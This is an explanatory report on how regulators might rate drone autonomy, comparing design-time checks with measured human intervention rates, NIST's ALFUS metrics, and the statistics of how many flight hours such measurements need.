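# Which Properties Should Be Used to Rate Autonomy: Simple Checks and Measured Human Intervention

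## What a regulator needs from an autonomy rating

An autonomy rating is a class or a number that describes how far a machine works without human help. Regulators want one because the same rule rarely suits both a drone that somebody flies by hand and a drone that flies itself while somebody watches a screen. To write different rules for the two, regulators need a property that distinguishes them. An official can check some properties, such as whether the pilot is able to take over, by reading a manual or looking at a control panel. Others, such as how often the pilot does take over, can be measured only over many hours of flying, which somebody has to pay for.

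Regulators of uncrewed aircraft face this choice now. In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight, where the people in charge are too far away to see the aircraft. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final text was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before its statutory deadline. In *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended that British law keep its present dividing line, which is whether a remote pilot can intervene.

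### How a remote pilot and an aircraft share the work

*Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (National Research Council, 2014) defines an uncrewed aircraft system to include the aircraft, the control station, the communication links, and the equipment for launching, recovering or deliberately ending a flight. The remote pilot is the person who is responsible for the flight but is not aboard the aircraft.

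A pilot or a machine has to keep the aircraft level, follow the route, look out for other traffic and decide what to do when the weather worsens. The council describes such tasks as a repeating cycle of observing the surroundings, making sense of them, deciding and acting. A digital flight control system may run that cycle thirty times a second, while a change of heading may need a single pass. Pilots and machines have divided these cycles differently over the years. During the 1990s, military drones began to fly between preset points without a pilot steering them, and the delay on satellite links made manual steering impractical anyway. The first ground station for the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, appeared in 1998 without a stick or rudder pedals.

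Its pilots still had a job, and so does the remote pilot of a drone that follows a stored program from takeoff to landing. The National Academies explain that even that flight needs a control link, because the pilot must be able to take direct command to avoid a collision or give way.

Autonomy depends on the system, its operator, the link between them and the place where they work. A parcel drone might cross farmland on a clear day while its pilot does nothing. Over a windy city with helicopters about, the same drone might need help every few minutes, and a more nervous pilot would intervene more often still. If the link drops, the drone has to manage alone, even if its designers never intended that. Engineers call the conditions for which they design a system its operational design domain, and a rating means little unless it specifies one. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy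 Based on Observable System Behavior*, quotes earlier work on this point: autonomy "cannot be separated from its context of mission and environmental complexity".

A single machine can also depend on people for one function and manage without them for another. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) gives two examples from weapons. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself, but a person chooses the target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but its triggering, navigation and mobility are not autonomous. Which of the two is more autonomous depends on the function being compared. Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that regulators would do better to write rules about the human's changing role than about "autonomy" itself. That seems right, and it is why the rating should measure how much a machine depends on people.

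### Autonomy, automation, capability and safety

These four words name properties that don't rise and fall together, though people often talk as if they do. A rating that mixes them up will mislead anyone who relies on it.

To automate a function is to have hardware and software carry it out instead of a person. *Enough Fluff* (Kaliardos, 2022), an FAA researcher's critique of how aviation talks about automation, treats this as a yes-or-no fact about each function. It finds the word "autonomous" too relative and subjective to help define functions. The Sperry autopilot shows the difference between automating a function and making an aircraft autonomous. At a Paris air show in 1914, it held an aircraft steady while both pilots stood on the wings. It had automated straight and level flight, but the pilots presumably still had to land the aircraft.

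The National Research Council looked for other markers of autonomy, such as learning from feedback or coping with the unexpected, and decided that no characteristic determines whether a system is autonomous. A regulator doesn't need to resolve that dispute, because whether a system learns doesn't determine how much help it needs.

Old target drones illustrate the difference between autonomy and capability. The Ryan Firebee flew without a remote pilot by dead reckoning, working out its position from speed, heading and elapsed time. It needed almost no human help in flight because its task was simple. A modern drone that inspects power lines can do far more but may need its pilot's help far more often.

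An autonomy rating cannot replace a safety assessment. A drone can hit a cable and crash before its pilot touches the controls, and that flight would count as having no interventions. Another drone may have had no accidents even though its pilot takes over for every landing. ASTM, an international standards body, argues in a white paper that an uncrewed aircraft can meet the safety intent of existing airworthiness rules however tasks are divided between the human and the system. A regulator can still use the rating to decide what to examine, since the safety of a heavily supervised aircraft depends partly on the pilot's training and workload, while the safety of a lightly supervised one depends mostly on its software.

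### What the rating is for

A rating could help decide which approval process an aircraft must go through. A serious objection is that, as Kaliardos points out, the FAA does not use automation categories when it approves the design of a crewed aircraft, because they hide the details that matter. Instead, specialists examine what may be hundreds of functions, including how each one works and which assumptions about the crew it depends on.

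That method is hard to apply to drones, which are numerous and short-lived. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) reports more than 860,000 registrations and notes that a manufacturer may build a model for only a few months before replacing it. A regulator therefore has to sort drones before reviewing them in detail. Under the proposed Part 108, the FAA would sort mainly by fleet size and by aircraft size, weight and speed, rather than by dependence on humans. Operators with small fleets and light aircraft would need only a permit, while others would need a certificate and a more thorough review. The FAA would consider human dependence indirectly, since its *BVLOS Fact Sheet* states that the agency would judge proposals to fly multiple drones case by case.

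An autonomy rating can also inform pilot training. Since 2016, remote pilots of small drones in the United States have taken a written test but no flying test, partly because drone designs vary too much for a uniform practical exam. The FAA's proposal would also drop the pilot certificate. A "flight coordinator" trained for the particular system would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Whoever designs that training has to know what kinds of intervention the aircraft needs, and roughly how often.

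*A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, a NASA-led paper (Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, 2022), describes schemes in which a few pilots operate many aircraft, which would lower costs and ease pilot shortages. The safe number of aircraft per pilot depends on how often each aircraft needs attention, for how long, and whether two are likely to need it at once.

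For liability, by contrast, the Law Commission wants a clear line so that the law places duties on the correct person. A remote pilot who can intervene has responsibilities much like those of a pilot on board. Once nobody can intervene, responsibility shifts towards the operator, the organisation that runs the flights. A court needs to know whether someone could intervene on a particular flight, which an average of 3.2 interventions per hour would not show. The line mostly affects who had which duties and who may have broken them, because aviation law already makes the operator pay for death or injury to passengers and for damage to third parties even when it is not at fault.

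Buyers and researchers also want to compare products, and Pittman treats comparison as one of the main reasons to measure autonomy. A number is more useful to them than a class, as long as every manufacturer obtained it under similar conditions.

### Design-time properties and run-time measures

A design-time property is one an assessor can establish from documents, hardware, code or settings, without watching normal operation. Examples are whether the pilot can intervene, which tasks the machine has, and how many aircraft the operator's manual assigns to each pilot. A run-time measure is a quantity an assessor can measure only by observing the system in operation or in a realistic trial. The main ones are the intervention rate, which is the number of interventions per flight hour or other unit of operation, and the intervention time share, which is the fraction of operating time during which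 a human is intervening.

Changing one phrase in a definition can change the kind of evidence a regulator needs. In 2011 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation standards, defined an autonomous aircraft as one that "does not allow" pilot intervention, which an inspector can check from the design. The National Research Council objected that hardly anyone would build such an aircraft, and preferred "does not require". Under the Council's wording, somebody has to fly the aircraft to find out whether it meets the definition.

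The fullest comparison of the two approaches comes from software. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, by reading their code. Reading code costs less than running the agent in a test environment, cannot cause harm, and can begin early in development and cover many versions. However, it misses behaviour that emerges only in complex surroundings, adjustments that users make as they go, and dependence on outside data or a network connection. Most of this also applies to aircraft. For example, a radio link specified in a design document does not guarantee reception behind a particular hill.

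The two kinds of evidence can conflict. Pittman warns that a system in operation may be more or less autonomous than its designers stated, and he considers both outcomes undesirable. He also notes that existing formulas for autonomy require a test apparatus and knowledge of the system's goals, which an outside observer lacks. A regulator, however, can demand both as a condition of approval.

A regulator would also have to require operators to keep the right records. Under the proposed Part 108, operators would log each flight's date, duration and path, and report total flight hours, losses of control or communication, and unplanned landings. The FAA's fact sheet lists no record of ordinary interventions by flight coordinators. With only the listed records, a regulator would know the flight hours but not the number of interventions, so it couldn't calculate an intervention rate.

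### Six tests for a candidate property

Whatever property a regulator has in mind, six tests help to judge it:

1. The property tracks human dependence if it changes when the system comes to need more or less human help.
2. Assessors agree on it if two competent people, given the same evidence, reach the same rating.
3. It is available before approval if the regulator can know it before deciding whether to let the system operate.
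4. Its cost is the money, expert time and flying needed to establish it and to verify it, meaning that the regulator or a trusted third party checks the claim.
5. It resists manipulation if the applicant cannot get a better rating without changing how much the system depends on people.
6. It survives a software update if the old rating still holds for the new version, or if somebody can renew it cheaply.

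Raters have trouble agreeing even on properties they can assess from a system's code. When three researchers rated ten applications this way, Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 on the question of what actions a system could take.

Operators can manipulate either kind of property. They can lower their intervention rate by telling pilots to keep their hands off the controls, or get credit for human control by installing an override that nobody could use in time. A person can also have formal control while exercising little judgment. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's example of a weapon operator who approves every recommended strike by "reflexively pressing a button".

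Tracking and early availability tend to conflict. The best evidence of how much help an aircraft needs comes from ordinary flights, which cannot begin without permission. The FAA describes a similar chicken-or-egg problem in its own rulemaking, because it needs data from operations to write reasonable rules for them. Short model lifetimes add to the difficulty. If a trial takes four months and the manufacturer changes the flight software in the fifth, the regulator may have a good measurement of a version that is no longer in use.

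A property can fail some of these tests and still be useful, depending on the rule that relies on it. A liability rule would hardly work if assessors disagreed about the property, and a staffing rule would be nearly useless if the property did not track how much a system depends on people. The following sections apply the tests to each candidate property.

### The trade-off

A coarse property may put unlike systems in one class, and a fine one may be too expensive or too uncertain to enforce. Suppose a regulator rates only whether the remote pilot can intervene. One pilot steers by hand for the whole flight, and another watches several aircraft and steps in once a month. Both pilots can intervene, so both systems fall into the same class. Better inspection will not separate them, because the inspector has already correctly found that both pilots can intervene.

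An intervention rate would separate them, but the regulator has to estimate it from a limited number of flights. The random error in that estimate shrinks only with more flight hours, and those hours count only if they are flown in conditions like those in which the aircraft will work. If the remaining error is wider than the gap between two classes, the regulator cannot defend its choice of class against an operator who disputes it. The Law Commission faced a similar problem when it considered a separate legal role of "flight supervisor" for people who oversee several aircraft and intervene only by exception. It decided against the role, partly because a supervisor would currently be hard to distinguish from a remote pilot.

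## Measuring how often and how much a human intervenes

Suppose a drone operator has logged every command its remote pilots sent during a year of flying. An assessor could count the interventions, add up how long they lasted, or sort the commands by how much of the task each one left to the aircraft. Two of these measures can rank the same pair of fleets in opposite orders.

The most detailed official list of such measures comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2003 it began holding workshops where government laboratories, military users and contractors tried to agree on how to describe the autonomy of uncrewed vehicles. The resulting *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) treats independence from humans separately from the difficulty of the mission and of the surroundings. Its metrics for human independence cover intervention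 time, planning, the authority level of commands, operator workload, and how well the machine communicates on its own initiative. They don't include the number of interventions per hour, which is probably the measure most people would think of first.

| Measure | What someone has to record | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Each intervention; flight hours | interventions ÷ flight hours | per hour |
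| Intervention time share | Start and end of each intervention; flight hours | intervention time ÷ flight time | % |
| Human share of the plan | Which parts of the plan a person made | human-made parts ÷ all parts | % |
| Authority level | The type of each command | none: each command gets a rank | step on a seven-step scale |
| Operator workload | Questionnaire answers, keystrokes or bodily signs | depends on the method | a score, or low/medium/high |
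| Behavioural independence ratio | Supervisor interactions; changes in the environment | (changes − interactions) ÷ changes | none (1 means no interactions) |

### Interventions per hour

The intervention rate is the easiest of these measures to record. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020), a review of the field, points out that a simple counter is enough. Some researchers instead report the mean time between interventions, which is roughly the reciprocal of the rate.

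*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) gives an example of such a count. On sixteen missions in Finland, Britain and Switzerland, a four-legged robot mapped trees while a safety operator stood by to steer it. The published results add up to 67 interventions in about 2 hours 50 minutes, or roughly 24 an hour. The robot still walked by itself for more than 90% of the time, because most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds.

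Two of the Finnish missions had similar intervention rates, with seven interventions each in about 14 and 16 minutes. But the reported averages imply that the operator drove for roughly 240 seconds in the first (29% of the mission) and 75 seconds in the second (8%). The robot sank into a bog during the first mission.

The count depends on how the researchers grouped commands. Operators reacted differently, and a single difficulty could produce several commands, so the researchers merged all commands within ten seconds into one intervention. A shorter window could have given a higher rate from the same log. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* (2021) also uses a ten-second threshold, counting a "period of autonomy" only when the robot has moved continuously for longer than that. Its researchers needed video as well as system logs to find those periods. Both thresholds are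 defensible, but a regulator who wants to compare manufacturers has to set the same one for all of them.

An intervention rate is better read only as a measure of how often people step in. There is little evidence that a low count means the machine is doing its job well, though *Common Metrics* notes that researchers often use it that way. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), sixteen people worked with a robot that could drive itself or be steered by them. The number of switches between the two modes did not correlate with performance, whether the person, the robot or both could make the switch. *Common Metrics* proposes that performance peaks at a moderate number of interventions, and concludes that the measure needs more study before anyone builds a standard on it.

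### Intervention time share

The time share adds what a count leaves out, which is how long each intervention lasts. The two measures have a simple relationship:

intervention time share = intervention rate × average length of an intervention

Two invented fleets show how much the second factor can matter.

| | Fleet A (invented) | Fleet B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours | 400 | 400 |
| Interventions | 12 | 4 |
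| Length of each | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total intervention time | 24 minutes | 2 hours |
| Intervention rate | 3 per 100 hours | 1 per 100 hours |
| Intervention time share | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Fleet A's rate is three times Fleet B's, but Fleet B's time share is five times Fleet A's. With so few events, some of the gap in the rates could be due to chance, but the two measures would still rank the fleets in opposite orders even if these figures held for years. Someone scheduling pilots would worry more about Fleet B, because each of its interventions takes a pilot away from other work for half an hour. An engineer who wants to know how often the software reaches its limits would pay more attention to Fleet A.

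NIST's version of the time share divides human intervention time by mission time. It connects the measure to neglect tolerance, meaning how well a machine copes while nobody attends to it. It also offers bands, each with a description of what people typically do:

| Share of time people spend interacting with the machine | What people do |
|---|---|
| Approaching zero | Almost nothing; the machine negotiates with the appropriate people itself |
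| 6% to 35% | Set strategic goals; the machine keeps them informed |
| 36% to 65% | Set tactical goals and approve decisions |
| 66% to 95% | Make the decisions and set waypoints |

Both invented fleets fall below all three numbered bands. Either would need 24 hours of intervention in its 400 flight hours to reach 6%, but Fleet B has two hours and Fleet A has 24 minutes. Both are therefore in the top class, "approaching zero", despite the fivefold difference between them. NIST gives no figure for this class, so it is unclear where a system at 5% belongs.

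NIST presented the bands as reference points that users could adapt. Some of its workshop participants suggested a logarithmic scale, in which each band covers, for example, ten times the share of the one before. That would distinguish systems better at the low end, where a drone that mostly flies itself is likely to fall. But it still wouldn't separate these two fleets if one band ran from 0.1% to 1%.

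The time share can also be low when there is a task that the machine cannot do. Suppose a pilot spends the last three minutes of every one-hour drone flight landing the drone by hand. The time share is 5%, less than NIST's lowest numbered band, although the drone cannot finish a flight without help. NIST acknowledges that a system's level may vary during a mission. A regulator could therefore ask for the time share of each phase of flight as well as the total.

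Names can also cause confusion. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that handle objects, uses "intervention rate" for a share of time. The rate is the fraction of time steps with an active intervention in each trial, averaged over the trials. This average can mislead when flights differ in length. Suppose a pilot flies one ten-minute trip entirely by hand and never touches the controls on a ten-hour trip. The average of the two shares is 50%, but the pilot intervened for only 1.6% of the total flight time. A regulator normally needs the second figure, because a duty roster has to cover hours, not trips.

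### The human share of the plan

Some machines need little help in flight because people planned their flights beforehand. A survey drone, for example, might follow a stored route without help from its pilot because somebody spent the morning drawing it. Neither the intervention rate nor the time share would include that work.

NIST's planning metric mixes up two quantities. Its name is "Ratio of Human Planning Time / Mission Time", but its description refers to the portion of the mission plan that a human generated in advance. If a person spends three hours planning a one-hour flight, the first quantity is 300%. The second would be 100% if the person planned the whole flight, but might be 20% if they spent those three hours on one difficult stretch and left the rest to software. Only the second fits the percentage scale that NIST prescribes, so the table above uses it.

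Measuring the human's share of a plan requires an agreed way of dividing the plan into parts, and planning software that records whether a person or the software set each part. Waypoints are easy to count, but they differ in importance. A planner who draws a single boundary around a hospital may determine the whole route, yet if the software then fills in 60 waypoints, a waypoint count would attribute most of the plan to the software. Reusing plans also complicates the measurement. An operator might fly the same human-made route 200 times, and the human's share would be 100% each time, even though the planning work per flight would be very small.

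Meakin (2021), in *Quantifying Turing*, separates executive autonomy, which is independence while carrying out the mission, from developmental autonomy, which is independence while preparing for it. This separation seems better for a regulator because pilots on duty and planners in an office need different training, and a mistake in a plan calls for a different safeguard from a mistake in the air.

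### The authority level of each command

NIST ranks commands by how much they leave the machine to decide, and a machine is more independent when people give it higher-level commands. "Inspect this power line," for example, leaves nearly everything to the aircraft, unlike "two degrees more rudder." From the highest level to the lowest, a person may assign a mission, strategic goals, tactical goals, mission tasks or a route, or may work through the autopilot or the servos, the small motors that move the control surfaces.

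To use the scale, an assessor has to classify every command in the log, which software can do if each button has a fixed meaning. Each command gets a rank, and averaging the ranks would be hard to defend because nobody has shown that the step from servo to autopilot equals the step from strategic goals to a whole mission. A regulator would do better to use the share of commands at each level, or the lowest level the pilot had to use. Neither figure measures how urgent a command was or how long the pilot spent on it.

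Ranking commands does at least answer an old objection to counting them. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, discuss work from 1991 that rated a robot as more autonomous the fewer commands it received and the less data it sent out for others to interpret. They object that such a count gives every command the same importance, which is generally right only for very simple tasks. They also quote a later formula that weighs commands by the information in them:

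autonomy = C × (control bits ÷ total message size)^−i × (contact time ÷ mission time)^−j

C, i and j are constants. The bits are a rough measure of the authority level, since steering by hand takes a steady stream of data and "return home" takes very little. But an order to end the flight could fit into a single bit and matter more than an hour of steering. The choice of constants also affects the scores considerably, even when the aircraft stay the same. If the two invented fleets had the same proportion of control bits, and their contact time equaled their intervention time, Fleet A would score five times as high as Fleet B with j set to 1, and 25 times as high with j set to 2.

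### Operator workload

Workload measures are meant to capture how demanding an intervention is, which its duration doesn't show. For example, one pilot may tap a button and wait for two minutes, while another spends two minutes dodging a helicopter. *Task-Level Authoring* measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was. Other methods track physical signs or test how well someone performs a second task at the same time.

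NIST lists workload among its metrics and suggests a scale of low, medium and high, but doesn't define the boundaries between them. To set those boundaries, it suggests measures such as the number of screens an operator handles, the number of clicks or keystrokes a task takes, and the percentage of time the operator could look away. These are easier to check than a questionnaire, but they measure somewhat different things. Merging three screens into one crowded screen would reduce the screen count but could well make the job harder.

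Workload also depends on the person and the control station as much as on the aircraft. NIST warns that evaluations can be highly subjective, and that training, experience and physical condition affect them. A manufacturer could lower the workload by redesigning the display, even if the drone still needed just as much help. That improvement should matter to a regulator setting limits on pilots' duty hours, but it isn't evidence that the drone has become more autonomous. Low workload may even be a bad sign if the pilot has stopped paying attention.

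### Interventions per change in the environment

Because the need for help depends so much on the surroundings, flight hours are a crude measure of how much an aircraft has had to cope with. The behavioural independence ratio in *Quantifying Turing* replaces hours with events. As Pittman reports the formula, it takes the number of changes in the state of the environment, subtracts the number of supervisor interactions, and divides the result by the number of changes:

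behavioural independence ratio = (environment changes − supervisor interactions) ÷ environment changes

Suppose a drone meets 200 changes on a flight, such as gusts, other aircraft and a blocked landing site, and its supervisor interacts with it ten times. The ratio is (200 − 10) ÷ 200, or 0.95. If the supervisor interacts ten times on a quiet flight with 20 changes, the ratio falls to 0.5. This is an attractive feature, because the drone handled far more by itself on the first flight. Pittman adds that Meakin maps the resulting level onto NIST's human-independence scale, which would let a regulator connect a measured number to a class.

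The difficulty is counting the changes. A sensor log that samples the wind every second may contain many more changes than one that samples it every minute, and the longer list raises the ratio without making the drone any less dependent on its supervisor. An applicant who controls the log can raise the score this way unless the regulator fixes in advance which events count as changes. The ratio can also be negative. A flight with 30 interactions and 20 changes scores −0.5.

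The score also ignores how long interventions last. If each of the invented fleets met 2,000 changes and each intervention were one interaction, Fleet A would score 0.994 and Fleet B 0.998. Fleet B ranks higher, as it does on the intervention rate, even though its pilots spent five times as long at the controls.

### What counts as an intervention

An intervention is an action by a human supervisor that changes what the machine would otherwise have done. An assessor cannot observe that alternative behavior and so has to infer it, simulate it, or adopt a convention. That choice can change a rating more than any difference between two aircraft.

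A pilot who watches a screen for eight hours and touches nothing has made no interventions, so the time share is zero, although the pilot must still be paid for those hours. NIST's documents leave some doubt about how to treat them. The terminology volume, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), has separate entries for intervention and interaction, but the 2007 volume describes its intervention-time ratio as the time operators spend "interacting with" the machine. On that wording, if Fleet A's pilots also spent four minutes of every flight hour exchanging messages with the aircraft, their share could rise from 0.1% to almost 7%. That would move them from the bottom of the scale into NIST's 6% to 35% band without any extra takeovers. It makes sense to record supervision time separately and keep it out of the intervention figures.

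Whether an approval is an intervention depends on what the machine does by default. If a drone waits at the edge of a zone until its pilot clicks "proceed", the click changes its behaviour, but if the drone proceeds unless the pilot objects, a click of agreement changes nothing. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents for chemistry, suggests measuring approvals separately, by dividing the number of mandatory human gates by the number of consequential decisions. A workflow with eight gates and 40 such decisions would score 0.2. An assessor might be able to get this score easily from the design, but the score counts every gate at which a person must approve, even if that person has never refused.

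A system whose pilot approves every decision can also fit two of NIST's bands. It matches the description of the 36% to 65% band, but if each approval takes two seconds, the pilot's interaction time may be close to zero, which would put the system at the top of the scale.

Precautionary takeovers are harder because they depend heavily on who is supervising. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to head for. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself. One experienced participant said afterwards that the robot might have recovered without help if the participant had "been more patient".

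The researchers then ran the simulation forward to compare each intervention with what the robot would have achieved alone. Experienced and intermediate participants improved on the robot overall. Novices made no significant difference, and some reduced the area it explored. The study included only five experienced people. Its analysis appears to treat all 108 runs as independent, though each person contributed four, so the differences are probably less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Everybody watched the same recordings, so differences in the robot's behavior cannot explain why people intervened at different times. A fleet with nervous new pilots could therefore easily get a worse rating than an identical fleet with veterans.

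Running the simulation forward is the most direct way to tell whether a takeover was necessary, but it needs a simulator that the regulator trusts. Asking the pilots is easier but much less reliable. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence out of ten, novices averaged 7.0 and experienced participants 6.8, even though the two groups' results differed.

Help that the machine requests seems easier to classify, since the machine has signalled that it needs a person. *Safe Embodied AI* counts such requests as interventions, but warns that the resulting figure is highly sensitive to the threshold at which the robot asks. A manufacturer could lower its intervention rate by raising that threshold, so that the drone continues in situations where it used to ask for help, which might be dangerous even though it would look like progress. NIST's metric for machine-initiated communication,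 by contrast, gives its highest rank to a machine that identifies the appropriate people and negotiates with them. The same request could therefore improve one human-independence score and worsen another. Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' study wanted the robot to ask, so a rating that discourages requests would also work against the people who supervise.

*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) separates the lag between a robot's request and the start of the human's response from the total time the robot waits, and also counts the requests that people ignore. Suppose a drone asks for help at noon, its pilot responds at 12:04, and the problem is over at 12:05. The pilot intervened for one minute, but the drone depended on the pilot for five. To support both figures, a log must record all three times and who started the exchange.

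The last case does not appear in the intervention log. In one of the four tunnels, the robot reached a junction late in the mission and chose a long passage it had already explored over a short one it had not. Only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake. If a supervisor had missed it in ordinary operation, the record would have shown flawless autonomy. Finding such cases requires searching incident reports or reviewing a sample of flights on which nobody intervened.

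This can change the result of a comparison. Suppose reviewers go through all the recordings from the two invented fleets. They decide that eight of Fleet A's twelve takeovers were only precautionary, and that Fleet B's pilots failed to step in three times when they should have. Fleet A then needed four interventions, or 1 per 100 hours. Fleet B needed seven, or 1.75 per 100 hours, so it needed help more often than Fleet A even though its intervention rate was lower. To find this out, the reviewers would have to go through 800 hours of flight, most of them uneventful.

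## How much evidence an intervention rate needs

Even if the reviewers had gone through all 800 hours and everyone accepted their labels, luck would still affect the comparison, because 400 flight hours contain only a handful of interventions. Most of the cost of measuring an intervention rate comes from flying enough hours to make luck unimportant.

### Chance in a small count

Statisticians usually start with the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. If the true rate is λ interventions per hour and a fleet flies T hours, the expected number of interventions is λT. The probability of recording exactly k of them is

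P(k) = (λT)^k × e^(−λT) ÷ k!

A fleet with a true rate of 3 interventions per 100 hours should average 12 in 400 hours, but any count from 6 to 18 would be unsurprising.

An assessor has to work in the other direction and infer the rate from the observed count. The exact 95% interval leaves out rates that would make that count very unlikely. If the true rate were at the lower end of the interval, a count this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the same is true of a count this low or lower if the rate were at the upper end.

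| | Fleet A (invented) | Fleet B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions in 400 hours | 12 | 4 |
| Observed rate per 100 hours | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Exact 95% interval per 100 hours | 1.6 to 5.2 | 0.3 to 2.6 |

If a regulator set the boundary between two classes at 2 interventions per 100 hours, it could not confidently assign either fleet to a class, because both intervals include 2.

The intervals overlap, but fleets can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly, so it is better to compare them directly. If the true rates were equal, each of the 16 interventions would be equally likely to come from either fleet, like a fair coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, would then happen about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08). That is above the usual 5% threshold, so 400 hours per fleet are not enough to reliably distinguish rates that differ threefold.

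If each fleet kept its rate for 800 hours, the counts would be 24 and 8, and p would fall to about 0.007. But an actual trial may not produce such typical counts. With true rates of 3 and 1 per 100 hours, each fleet would need roughly 850 hours to give the assessor an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 400 hours each, the chance is below 50%.

### When interventions cluster

All these figures are valid only if the interventions are independent and the rate is steady. Bad weather can violate both conditions. Suppose Fleet A's 12 interventions all happened on three stormy days, four on each. The assessor then has only three independent events. If every storm causes four interventions, the interval for Fleet A's rate widens from 1.6–5.2 to about 0.6–8.8 per 100 hours.

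Pilots can cause clusters too. If only two people supervise a trial, the result depends heavily on their habits, however many hours they log. A software fault can also cause clusters by repeatedly triggering the same takeover until somebody fixes it.

An assessor can check for clustering by counting the interventions on each day. If the days have similar flight hours, then under the Poisson model the variance of those counts should be close to their mean, and a much larger variance suggests clusters. The assessor can then treat each day or storm as the unit of analysis, which gives a more reliable, though usually wider, interval.

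The rate may also change over time. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that a constant-rate model may not hold if a vehicle's reliability or surroundings change during testing. They still consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. That seems reasonable for a fixed version of a drone on a settled route, but much less so for a new drone updated every fortnight.

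### The rule of three

A manufacturer may want to show only that its drone's intervention rate is below some limit. The simplest evidence is a long trial with no interventions at all. Under the Poisson model, the probability of such a trial is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, the trial must be long enough that a drone exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3 ÷ λ

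For a limit of 1 intervention per 1,000 hours, T is about 3,000 hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact upper limit for n separate trials, such as patients, as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. The rule is common in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, its origin is unknown, but medical writers were discussing it by 1975.

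After one intervention, the manufacturer would need about 4,700 hours in total to support the same claim. Even a drone that needs help once in 3,000 hours on average, which is three times better than the limit, has a 63% chance of failing the trial by needing at least one intervention.

A record may also show no interventions because nobody noticed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a drug trial reports none. For drones, the corresponding question is whether the log would have captured a brief spoken correction from a pilot to a colleague at another console.

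Aviation regulators already use this arithmetic for loss of control rather than human intervention. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the British Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) use a scale called SAIL, short for specific assurance and integrity level. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) links each level to a maximum rate at which an operation may go out of control. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) names the rule of three and sets a nominal 3,000 flight hours for level III. CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methoology* gives 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 failure-free hours for the first four levels, and describes the method as infeasible above level V.

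Interventions and losses of control are different events, and a pilot who intervenes in time may well prevent a loss of control. But a manufacturer that has to fly 3,000 hours anyway could record interventions on the same flights and pay only for the extra recording and review. Not every manufacturer has to fly those hours, because in EASA's *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS*, the standard route for level III is to declare that the design meets published requirements, and flight testing is the alternative.

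### Why rarer interventions cost more to measure

Estimating a rate takes far more flying than showing that it is below a limit. At 95% confidence, the relative error of the estimate is roughly 1.96 ÷ √x, where x is the number of interventions observed. Estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value therefore requires enough flying to observe about 96 interventions.

| Intervention rate | Hours without an intervention to show the rate is lower | Hours to estimate this rate to within 20% |
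|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10 hours | 30 | 960 |
| 1 per 100 hours | 300 | 9,600 |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 960,000 |

At 24 interventions an hour, the forest-mapping robot would produce 96 interventions in about four hours. Fleet B would need 9,600 hours. If an update then cut Fleet B's intervention rate to a tenth, measuring the new rate equally well would take 96,000 hours. The cost per flight hour would have to fall tenfold to keep the total cost of the measurement the same.

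Regulators can avoid some of this by asking for less precision at the top of the scale. If they need to know only whether a drone requires help less than once in 1,000 hours, they can use the second column and ignore the third. But they could not use that evidence to rank two drones that both passed.

### The mileage argument

Driverless cars are the best-known example of this problem. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that people drove in the United States. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

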